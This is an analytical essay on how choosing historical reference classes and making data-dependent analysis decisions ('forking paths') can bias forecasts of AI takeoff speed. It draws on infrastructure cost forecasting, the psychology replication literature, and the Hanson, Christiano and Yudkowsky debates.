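# Reference class choice and forking paths in arguments about AI takeoff

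## Takeoff, discontinuity and forecasting from similar cases

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Some researchers expect this to take decades, while others expect it to take months or less. No one has observed a takeoff, so much of the debate relies on comparisons with past cases, called historical analogues. Writers have compared AI with nuclear weapons, steamships and the evolution of humans, and these comparisons suggest different speeds.

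Reasonable people can defend several of these analogues, and whoever picks one already knows how that case turned out. Statisticians call such a choice an analyst degree of freedom, meaning that another choice would also have been defensible and could have changed the result. When such choices depend on the data, they bias the answer even if the analyst only ever runs one analysis, a problem called forking paths. How much this matters for takeoff depends on what the forecasts are about and on how forecasting from past cases works when it works well.

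### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Researchers often measure it in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rises by ten in a single step, that step counts as ten years of progress. This definition doesn't specify which quantity is tracked or what it is measured against. In arguments about takeoff, "discontinuous" can mean a jump in capability relative to calendar time. It can also mean a jump relative to inputs, so that a little more computing power, research effort or data produces far more capability than before. Or it can mean a sudden effect on the world, most often on economic output.

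*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on the assumption of continuity relative to inputs, meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) The plan does not assume that capabilities will rise smoothly over time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort will rise sharply, and capabilities could then jump within a short time even though their relation to research effort has not changed.

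A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts numbers on this possibility. It tracks an index of capability, F, which runs from 0, for an AI that can automate coding, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The index grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta\, e^{\rho F} \sqrt{x}$$

where x is the computing power that goes into capability research, θ is a constant, and the exponential term stands for the help that AI gives to its own improvement. Total computing power doubles every six months throughout. Because of the square root, four times the research compute only doubles the pace, so research capacity doubles once a year. The calibration sets ρ so that research with the same compute runs ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom.

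F changes smoothly in this equation, but it takes about 15 months to reach one half and only about 3 more to reach 1. Integrating the equation shows that the first half of the index uses roughly 76% of the research capacity spent over the whole period. The second half goes faster because it needs only the remaining 24%, which arrives when capacity is at its largest. Plotted against compute alone, capability bends sharply upward near the end. If the AI's own contribution is also counted as research effort, the plot is a straight line, since F then grows in exact proportion to effort. "Smooth" and "abrupt" can therefore both be correct descriptions of one curve. The calibration is illustrative and the index has no natural unit (the modeller chooses where halfway is), so the 15 and 3 months are not a forecast.

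Effects on the world add a further complication. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Holding human output fixed at 100 gives these figures:

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
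| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output grows at the same rate in every row, but world output barely grows in the first year and doubles in the last. Conversely, a sudden jump in AI capability may affect the economy gradually if firms take years to adopt it.

The best-known test of takeoff speed also uses world output. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy, and thought the acceleration more likely. To make the disagreement testable, he defined takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

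The test is clear, but its result can be sensitive to the growth rate of AI output. In the table above, the first one-year doubling starts in year 4. Over the four years before that, output rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling, so the example is almost exactly on the line between slow and fast takeoff. Takeoff would be comfortably slow if AI output grew 2.5-fold a year and fast if it grew fourfold, even though the AI curve is an equally smooth exponential in all these cases.

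"Slow" is also a misleading word for progress that passes the test. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but far too steep to ski down. Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Other writers reject output as a measure altogether, arguing that AI could pass a point of no return before growth statistics change.

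Anyone who counts jumps in the history of technology to forecast takeoff therefore has to say which kind of jump they are counting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes this kind of argument. Its first reason for expecting continuity relative to inputs is that large discontinuous jumps are rare among past metrics of technological progress. Forecasting from a set of similar cases in this way has a long record outside AI.

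### The outside view

The method goes back to work that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells Kahneman's story of an example. Kahneman had joined a team of academics and teachers who were writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team wrote down how many more months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of comparable teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. The expert also couldn't name any way in which the present team was better. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

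The expert reached the estimate in months by taking the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people and the next steps. The estimate in years came from the outside view, which means setting those details aside and forecasting from the record of similar cases. Those cases are the reference class, and the share of them that had the outcome in question is the base rate. As the expert remembered it, the base rate of giving up was about 40%.

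Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. Cost forecasts had been too low throughout the roughly seventy years for which there were data. Average overruns were 20.4% for roads, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 44.7% for rail projects. The errors neither scattered around zero nor shrank as methods improved, so honest error could not fully explain them. Flyvbjerg blamed optimism and deliberate understatement by promoters who wanted their projects approved.

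The procedure, reference class forecasting, has three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, sets out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within the distribution. For British roads, the class held 172 completed projects. In 80% of them the overrun was 32% or less, so the base rate of a larger overrun is one in five. If planners estimate a new motorway at £100 million and will accept a one-in-five risk of exceeding the budget, they should ask for £132 million. If they will accept an even chance, they should ask for £115 million. The forecaster does not need to know anything about the soil or the contractor. A planner may use a smaller uplift only with evidence that the people estimating this road are better at it than their predecessors were.

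### Evidence that the method improves forecasts

The first support for forecasting from similar cases came from experiments. Flyvbjerg describes one in which new college students rated their future performance against their peers and, on average, expected to beat 84% of them. A second group answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores before giving their ratings. Their average rating was 20% lower, but still overconfident.

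The British government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003, which provided something closer to a field test. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 British transport projects approved after that date with earlier British projects and with 68 American projects planned with a different technique. The average British overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Britain sets budgets that half of its projects should meet, and 62% met them. The United States aims for 70% and reached 53%.

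These are large differences, but the comparison is rough. The 38% comes from an older Treasury study of 50 public projects of several kinds, because the government had not kept the records needed for a like-for-like comparison. Park could include only completed projects, which leaves out those cancelled because they went so badly. For roads alone, the difference between the two countries is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085). The British results also range from 58% under budget to 176% over. Adding a standard uplift to every estimate will correct an average bias, and will reduce overruns almost mechanically by making budgets bigger, but it doesn't help identify which projects will go badly wrong.

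Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles from the wider literature and also found a generally positive but mixed record. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. It offered no clear gain for transport projects in Iceland, where forecasts were already fairly accurate, and none in a long case study of a Danish megaproject, where politics continued to influence the estimates. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad dams and some good ones, with no overall economic benefit. In one comparison with two rival techniques, it performed best only when the past projects were sufficiently similar to the new one.

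In the successful cases, forecasters had dozens or hundreds of past projects of recognisably the same type, with records of both the estimate and the final cost. Projects finished within years, so forecasters could check whether their uplifts had been right and adjust them. Even under these conditions, choosing the class takes judgement. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that identifying the right one "involves both art and science". It adds that a planner of an ordinary railway would find a class easily and spend most of the effort on getting good data.

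Takeoff meets none of these conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Too few predictions have come due for anyone to check how well calibrated the forecasters are. Flyvbjerg conceded that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Both concessions apply to AI. The nearest parallel in the building literature may be the fusion power plant. Since nobody has built one, Cantarelli and colleagues report that the engineers who have tried to estimate its cost recommend a class of non-fusion projects of similar novelty and complexity. That proposal is sensible, but forecasters still have to decide which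 projects count as similar.

### The reference class problem

Classification can change a forecast substantially even where the data are good. In the British scheme that Flyvbjerg describes, guided buses on wheels count as roads and guided buses on tracks count as rail. At a 50% chance of overrun, the uplift is 15% for a road and 40% for rail, so a busway estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £115 million or £140 million, depending on its category. The British government published the categories in advance. If planners had been free to choose, those who wanted a project to look cheap could have classified it as a road.

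Philosophers have long recognized this difficulty. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out that anything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. He asked readers to suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten consumptives. Both statistics could be true, and a consumptive Englishman belongs to both classes, so it is unclear whether he should go. In the twentieth century Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, named this the problem of the reference class. To find the probability of a single event, we must first put it in a class, and different classes give different probabilities.

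Reichenbach's theory defines a probability as a frequency in some class, so one has to name the class. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the other main theories of probability face versions of the same problem. On the classical theory, a probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, and someone has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. On the logical theory, it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and someone has to decide which evidence to use. On the propensity theory, it is the physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and its value depends on which features of the set-up belong in the description.

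The most promising escape is to treat probabilities as degrees of belief, or credences. A forecaster can say "my credence in a fast takeoff is 20%" without mentioning a reference class. Hájek grants that some theories avoid the problem this way, including those that require only that a person's credences be consistent with one another. But he calls these "no-theory" theories, because they don't make clear why anyone should let such numbers guide their reasoning or actions. Once a theory adds that credences should be constrained by something in the world, such as observed frequencies, the forecaster again has to decide which frequencies to use. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) makes a similar argument against the proposal that doctors can avoid the problem by interpreting a patient's risk as a credence.

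Hájek thinks half of the puzzle can be dissolved. He takes conditional probability to be the basic notion, so there is no single probability of an overrun. There is one probability given that the project is a road and another given that it is a guided bus, and the two do not contradict each other. The practical half remains, because the planner has one budget to set and has to know which of these probabilities to act on. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed rules for choosing, and statistical tools can help a forecaster who makes many predictions at once, but as Roth and Tolbert (2025) note in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, those tools do not solve the problem for an individual case. Takeoff is an individual case, and a forecaster who offers the history of technology as a reason for a credence about it has already chosen a class, even if the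 forecast doesn't say so.

### Loose uses of the outside view

In debates about AI, choosing a reference class often turns into what the 2017 essay *The Outside View isn't magic* calls "reference class tennis", in which one side insists that a case belongs in a class and the other denies it. The essay treats the outside view as ordinary induction, in which a pattern in very few data points may be a coincidence, especially if someone selected the points.

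Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects more broadly to how people use the phrase "the outside view". He collected the things that people around him called by that name and found that they included extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting a guess for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments and forecasting studies had given one specific method a good reputation, and he thought people were using that reputation to justify habits that the studies had never tested. He proposed dropping the phrase and naming the actual method each time. In his scheme, an analogy is like a reference class, but it may rest on very few cases and a weaker resemblance.

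Some readers replied that the remedy was too strong. One argued that people in general still pay too little attention to the record of similar cases, and that if they give up bad outside-view reasoning they may replace it with worse inside-view reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, worried instead that people would relabel whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. As a test, he suggested that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy rather than forecasting from a reference class. Another reader objected that this is a matter of degree, since even predicting this year's Christmas shopping from last year's requires judging that the two years are alike. That seems right, and it means there is no sharp line between forecasting from the 172 British roads and forecasting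 from a handful of famous inventions. The difference in degree is still very large, though, and almost all the evidence that reference classes improve forecasts comes from cases like the roads.

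## Forking paths and how they differ from cherry-picking

Takeoff forecasters choose their own reference class, unlike British road planners, who had to use the government's categories. Statisticians have studied forking paths mostly in psychology, where researchers often decide how to analyse an experiment after seeing the data.

### Four kinds of test

Psychologists usually report a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one they observed if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A researcher who studies an effect that doesn't exist should therefore get a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time. But this holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

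Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish four procedures in *The garden of forking paths*. In their notation, y is the data, T is the test, and φ stands for the choices behind the test, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare.

- One fixed test, $T(y)$. There is only one way to analyse the data.
- A test fixed in advance from a set, $T(y;\phi)$. Several tests were possible, and the researcher committed to one before seeing the data.
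- A single test whose form depends on the data, $T(y;\phi(y))$. The researcher runs one test but would have run a different one on different data.
- Open fishing, $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best result.

Fishing clearly raises the false-positive rate above the 5% that a test fixed in advance maintains. Gelman and Loken argue that a single test can also raise it if the test's form depends on the data. They think most researchers work this way. When critics raise the problem, researchers hear an accusation of fishing and truthfully deny it, as if the only alternative to fishing were a plan made in advance.

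One of their examples is a study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who surveyed 100 volunteers online and 24 students. They reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. The theory linked reddish colours to sexual attraction, so a result for red alone or pink alone would have fitted it just as well. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Another team, writing about fertility and voting in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If Beall and Tracy had found many women wearing red in the first days of the cycle, they could have dropped those days and correctly said that they were following the literature.

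Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believed them, but argued that a hypothesis stated in words corresponds to many possible statistical tests, and that the data had influenced which of those tests seemed natural. Each choice felt like the only sensible one, but other choices would have felt that way if the data had been different, and many of those would also have led to a significant result.

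*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the version of the paper published in the magazine American Scientist, describes a strong link that Brian Nosek and two colleagues found between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with every analysis decision fixed in advance. The repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance if the original estimate was right, but its p-value was 0.59.

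### How quickly a few choices add up

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure the effect of flexible choices. They generated 15,000 samples of pure noise for each scenario, starting from an experiment with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave p < 0.05.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
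|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one fixed test | 5% |
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or not | 12.6% |
| Choose the outcome measure and add observations | 14.4% |
| Do both of these and also choose whether to control for gender | 30.9% |
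| Do all four | 60.7% |

No single freedom raises the false-positive rate above 13%, but the four together raise it to 61%. To show that this could happen with real people, Simmons and colleagues played songs to students and reported that those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard a control song (p = 0.040). They initially reported 20 students, two songs and a correction for father's age. They had in fact tested 34 students with three songs, collected about a dozen measures, and checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the correction for father's age, p was 0.33.

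The simulation covers only effects that don't exist and researchers who use all four freedoms, so its 61% can't show that most published results in psychology are false. According to *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), the paper that reported the simulation shook the field because it suggested that they could be. The simulation also counts a false positive whenever any version of the analysis is significant, which makes it a model of fishing. A researcher who runs one data-dependent test would reach 61% only if their choices led to a significant version whenever there was one.

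Data-dependent choices therefore raise the false-positive rate when they favor a particular answer, but not merely because they depend on the data. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, separates forks that steer toward a wanted result from neutral ones, such as a rule to transform scores if they are skewed. If the reason for taking a path has nothing to do with whether its result will be significant, the false-positive rate stays at 5%, because the researcher runs only one test on any given sample. Rubin calculates that three neutral forks create eight potential tests and raise the rate to 33.66%, but that is the chance that at least one of eight independent tests is significant.

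### Carrying the idea over to reference classes

Gelman and Loken were writing about experiments and surveys. Extending their idea to takeoff takes a further argument, which has five premises:

- Several reference classes are defensible.
- They give different base rates.
- The analyst already knows the outcomes.
- The choice of class responds to those outcomes.
- The alternatives go unreported.

If all five are true, the published base rate will be biased even if the analyst seriously considered only one class.

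There is good evidence from a related question that several reference classes are defensible and give different estimates. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and gives reasons for and against each. Over fifty years, the weighted averages were 6.7% for the emergence of a much more capable species, 3.9% for threatening inventions, 2.3% for defects in consumer products and 0.005% for known extinction threats such as asteroids. Depending on how the classes were combined and interpreted, the estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These figures concern catastrophe, not the speed of takeoff, but anyone forecasting takeoff has to choose among similar classes. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo) includes a sample statement in which the speaker is torn between treating AI as a technology and treating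 it as a new intelligent species.

The claim that several reference classes are defensible would be false if one class clearly produced better forecasts than the others, or if someone argued convincingly that no class is defensible. Another of Kokotajlo's sample statements is that AGI has no good reference class. If the defensible classes all had similar rates of discontinuity, it wouldn't matter which one a forecaster chose, or why.

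When the cases are famous, we can safely assume that the analyst knows the outcomes. Anyone who proposes nuclear weapons as a guide to AI knows what happened in 1945. Gelman and Loken say something similar about their own election research, where they have worked with the public data for so long that committing to an analysis in advance would mean very little. The assumption would be wrong for a forecaster who used obscure technologies without first looking up their histories, or who let someone else draw the cases from a list.

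It is much harder to show that the choice of class responds to the outcomes. Simmons and colleagues cite a large literature in which people resolve ambiguity in their own favour and sincerely believe their justifications, which makes it plausible that forecasters do the same. If people who expect a fast takeoff cited classes full of jumps, and people who expect a slow one cited classes with few, there would also be an innocent explanation, because someone who thinks for independent reasons that nuclear weapons are the best comparison ought to expect something abrupt.

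An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could describe unfamiliar technologies to forecasters, tell different groups different things about which ones had advanced in sudden jumps, and ask which technologies most resemble AI. If the groups chose the same ones, that would be evidence against the premise. No one seems to have tried this with takeoff forecasters, so this step remains a reasonable suspicion.

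Writers differ in whether they report the alternatives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes its low base rate for jumps from one search of the history of technology, by Grace and colleagues. Freitas-Groff reports every class in the analysis along with its minimum, maximum and averages. The essay *Multitudinous outside views*, by an experienced forecaster, recommends consulting several classes instead of looking for the correct one. When forecasters follow this advice, readers can see the spread, and the charge of forking paths is much weaker.

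### Where the paths fork

Choosing a class is only the start. An analyst who counts past discontinuities has to decide:

- which cases to include
- which metric to follow in each case
- which trend line to measure a jump against
- what threshold a jump must pass to count
- which time window to examine
- what unit to count: technologies, metrics or individual jumps

Some of these choices look like just data preparation. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman sees little difference between such choices and the choice of what to test, since both give the analyst flexibility.

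An invented example shows how they interact. Suppose a performance record stood at 10 in year 0, 20 in year 10 and 40 in year 20, and then leapt to 80. If the analyst assumes exponential growth, the record had been doubling every ten years, so the leap is worth ten years of progress. If the analyst draws a straight line through the last ten years, the old rate was 2 units a year and the leap is worth 20 years. A straight line through the whole period gives a rate of 1.5 units a year and a leap of about 27 years. With a threshold of 15 years, the leap counts as a discontinuity under either straight line but not under the exponential.

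Now suppose that two other metrics for this technology, say cost and reliability, improved smoothly. Measured against one of the straight lines, the technology gives one jump in one case if we count technologies, but one in three if we count metrics. Grace and colleagues found several events equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one metric. A technology that researchers track on many metrics has more chances to meet that standard.

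None of these options is obviously wrong, so all of them are available. Simmons and colleagues found the same thing in the way roughly 30 psychology articles treated slow responses. Some researchers excluded responses slower than 1,000 milliseconds, while others excluded only those slower than 5,000. Even two options at each of the six forks give 64 specifications, or complete sets of choices that each produce one result. Choosing how to summarise the results adds another fork. In Freitas-Groff's class of newly capable species, the weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7% and the weighted geometric mean is 0.5%.

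### How far selection can move a base rate

A calculation shows how much difference the choice of class can make on its own. Suppose there are ten defensible classes of five technologies each, with no technology in more than one class, and that every technology had a 20% chance of a discontinuity. The classes then differ only by luck. Let F(k) be the probability that a class contains k jumps or fewer. The class with the most jumps contains, on average,

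$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\left(1-F(k)^{10}\right)\approx 2.47$$

jumps, and the class with the fewest contains

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\left(1-F(k)\right)^{10}\approx 0.019.$$

Dividing by five gives base rates of about 49% and 0.4%. One forecaster could report that about half of comparable technologies had jumped, and another that almost none had, even though both used accurate data and the true rate was 20%.

A forecaster can also skew her base rate without searching all ten classes for an extreme. Suppose she expects jumps and starts with one class. If it contains no jumps, she decides on reflection that it was a poor match for AI and switches to another, which she reports whatever it contains. Her base rate will average 27%. She has published only one class and may well remember it as the only serious candidate.

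Real classes overlap because many of them include the same famous inventions, and this narrows the gap. If all ten classes share three of their five technologies, the averages become about 38% and 12%. The shared cases also raise or lower every class's average together, so agreement among overlapping classes is weaker evidence than it looks. Larger classes narrow the gap as well. Ten separate classes of fifty technologies each would give about 29% and 12%. This fits Gelman and Loken's observation that multiple possible comparisons do less harm when samples are large and measurements are good.

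### Cherry-picking and other neighbours

Cherry-picking means selecting cases because they support a conclusion and leaving out those that don't. A forecaster who lists twenty inventions, sees that four jumped, and writes only about those four is cherry-picking. The forecaster knows about the other sixteen, and anyone who found the original list could prove they were left out.

A forecaster on a forking path may never have made such a list. Suppose she was struck by how suddenly one particular weapon arrived. AI's military importance then seems like its most relevant feature, so she takes military technologies as her reference class and honestly counts all of them, including those that developed smoothly. If the striking case had been medical, AI's importance to science would have seemed more relevant, and she would have counted scientific technologies. She has discarded no evidence, so showing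 the bias would require knowing what she would have done if history had gone differently.

Motivated reasoning comes from wanting a particular answer, and it can occur even when there is no reference class to choose. A manager whose plans depend on gradual progress might be given a list of cases that someone else drew up, then search for errors in the data on cases that look like jumps and accept the smooth ones. Wanting a particular answer can also lead someone down a forking path, and Simmons and colleagues attribute such choices to ambiguity combined with a desire for significant results. But the woman with the military technologies took a forking path just because of a vivid memory, though she had no stake in the answer.

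The reference class problem would remain even if nobody preferred a particular answer or knew any outcomes. For example, the guided busway could count as a road or as rail. Fixing its category in advance prevented planners from choosing the convenient one but didn't show that the category was right. For the same reason, preregistration (a dated public record of one's choices, made before the results are known) can prevent forking paths without solving the reference class problem.

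### Does the argument survive without significance tests?

Arguments about takeoff don't use significance tests. Nobody computes a p-value for the claim that AI resembles nuclear weapons, so there is no 5% error rate to inflate, and the 61% has no direct counterpart in the takeoff debate. But the calculation with ten classes didn't involve a significance test either. Selection biases an estimate in the same way whether or not the analyst goes on to test it.

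A forecaster might also reply that forecasting means learning from history, so if military technologies turn out to jump more often than others, a good forecaster should use that fact. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, and a statistician who commented on Gelman's post gives an example of a real pattern found by looking at data. While classifying tumours, he found a strong effect of the day of the week on which doctors took the sample. No one would have planned to look for it, but it was real, because samples taken on Fridays sat in a freezer until Monday. He could confirm the pattern by asking how the laboratory worked, and psychologists can often run a new experiment, but a forecaster who notices a pattern in the history of technology has few new cases on which to check it.

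Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, departs from his earlier paper and raises a more fundamental objection. (A Type I error is a false positive.) Suppose a researcher tests for a gender difference in liking for ice cream in several European countries and reports only the result for France. Rubin argues that this may bias a claim about Europe but not one about France, because the French test has the same error rate however many other tests the researcher ran. Similarly, if a researcher decides to include a control variable after looking at the data, the error rate for the test with that variable is still 5%. The rate rises only if the researcher makes a broader claim that a significant result either with or without the variable would have supported.

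This is right about the French test in isolation, but it is less reassuring to someone who reads only what researchers choose to report. If there is no real difference in any of twenty countries, and a researcher reports whichever results are significant, the researcher will have something to report 64% of the time, and every reported result will be false.

For takeoff, Rubin's argument supports the base rate as a description of its own class. If three out of five military technologies jumped, that is true however the forecaster came to choose military technologies. But the forecaster uses the figure to draw a conclusion about AI, which is outside the class, and that is like generalizing from France to Europe. Rubin accepts that selective reporting can mislead people who generalize this way. He calls the result a theoretical error rather than a statistical one, and he recommends several remedies,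 including multiverse analysis, which means reporting the results of all defensible analyses. He also thinks that readers can judge a hypothesis by the quality of its rationale, without knowing what inspired it. That helps less with reference classes, because when several have a good rationale, readers can't tell from the rationale whether the outcomes influenced the choice.

### The Bayesian objection

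Bayesians, who update their degrees of belief on evidence, may object that a forecaster should consider what happened and ignore the analyses that someone might have run in other circumstances. Rubin's 2017 paper offered Bayesian methods as a way to avoid the problem for this reason. The objection succeeds for a forecaster who uses all the evidence, including the classes that support the opposite conclusion. Gelman and Loken likewise say that a correct Bayesian result must take account of all the data, not just the highlighted comparison. Readers can't do this, because they see only the evidence that the forecaster selected.

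Bayesian methods don't correct for the selection automatically. Simonsohn (2014), in *Posterior-Hacking*, simulated researchers who were willing to use any of four kinds of flexibility on data with no real effect. They obtained p < 0.01 in 20.1% of cases and a Bayes factor above 3 in 20.8%. A Bayes factor above 3 means that the data were more than three times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not. Simmons and colleagues add that researchers using Bayesian methods have one more choice to make, the prior, which is the probability they start from. In forecasts about AI, the reference class often supplies the prior, so the choice of class affects the forecast before any updating begins.

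Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, explains what a reader of selected evidence should do instead. Suppose a researcher keeps drawing observations until one falls in some region C and reports only that one. The usual likelihood, p(x | θ), is then the wrong one to use. The reader has to divide it by the chance of landing in C:

$$p(x \mid \theta, \text{selection}) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)}{p(x' \in C \mid \theta)}$$

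Here θ is the quantity of interest and x′ is any single draw. If C is very narrow, the numerator and denominator depend on θ in almost the same way, so θ cancels out. The reader would have seen nearly the same number whatever the value of θ, so seeing it should not change their beliefs about θ.

The same reasoning applies to reference classes. Suppose a reader thinks that technologies of the relevant kind jump either 20% or 40% of the time, and that the two rates are equally likely. An advocate of fast takeoff then presents a class in which at least two out of five technologies jumped. If the advocate chose the class without regard to outcomes, the chance of seeing that many jumps was 26% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one. The reader should then raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 72%. But an advocate who can search ten separate classes will find at least one like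 this 95% of the time at the lower rate, and almost always at the higher one. In that case the reader should move only from 50% to 51%. To correct for this, the reader needs to know how many classes the advocate could have presented, and an advocate who followed a forking path may not know that number either.

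## The analogues that takeoff arguments have chosen

The best-known arguments about takeoff draw on the growth of the world economy, human evolution, a few famous inventions and ordinary technology, though each author could have chosen other cases.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), made one of the earliest of these arguments. Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. A combination of three growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, described the estimates well. Within each mode the economy doubled at regular intervals, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century and double the economy in days.

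A later version of the argument starts with the growth of animal brains. Yudkowsky lists the figures for this version in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Each speed-up in the last column is one doubling time divided by the next.

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
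| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | about 1730 | 58 years at first, 15 now | 57 times |

If the next speed-up falls within this range, today's 15-year doubling time will shrink to between three weeks and three months. But the 57 comes from comparing the modern economy with farming. Early industry, which doubled every 58 years, grew only 15 times faster than farming, and a speed-up of that size today would give a doubling time of about a year. Hanson's forecasts have also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his 1998 mailing-list announcement of the work, he gave a range of one month to four years. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the economy to double every month or faster, after a change lasting less than five years.

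The class is also very small, since three modes contain only two transitions. Animal brains add a third, but then the series switches from brain size to population to the economy. Hanson concedes that the data on the early eras are poor. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his summary of the forecast, which is conditional on taking the model of separate modes seriously and on a new transition resembling the old ones.

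Economic growth may not have had separate modes. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built another model of long-run growth pointed out that if a model is just a curve plus an unspecified error, every curve fits, including the Manhattan skyline. Someone who sees one continuous acceleration in the same data has less reason to expect a sudden change. The data from recent decades alone show growth slowing, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found it unclear whether to extrapolate this slowdown or the longer acceleration.

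### Human evolution, the nuclear pile and the Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky relies on cases where a small change had an enormous effect. He set out many of them in 2021, in written conversations with Christiano and other researchers.

Yudkowsky gives most weight to human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations, and humans were never selected for that ability. He infers that a small improvement to a mind can make it capable in a huge number of new areas at once. An AI project could come across an improvement like this, and the systems just before it might have had little effect on the world.

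Christiano had answered this in "Takeoff speeds" by arguing that evolution was not optimising for what made humans powerful. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly as side effects. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful from the start, so usefulness should improve more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates this argument into two claims, that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and that people will continually optimise for whatever makes AI more capable. Christiano's argument needs both claims. If a simple change could have made chimpanzees far better at culture, the lack of selection for culture would explain why that change came so late, but AI developers might also overlook a similar change for years.

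Yudkowsky replied that a difference in goals is a reason to expect a different path, but doesn't show that the new path will be smooth. Evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human with few genetic changes, so such a step must be possible.

The two also disagreed about how humans became so intelligent. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons, and noted that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He argued that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain would have been a relatively small burden for them. He concluded that hominids had better algorithms. Christiano was in effect using a rival reference class, all the lineages whose brains grew quickly. In that class,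 humans look more like the latest point on an accelerating trend.

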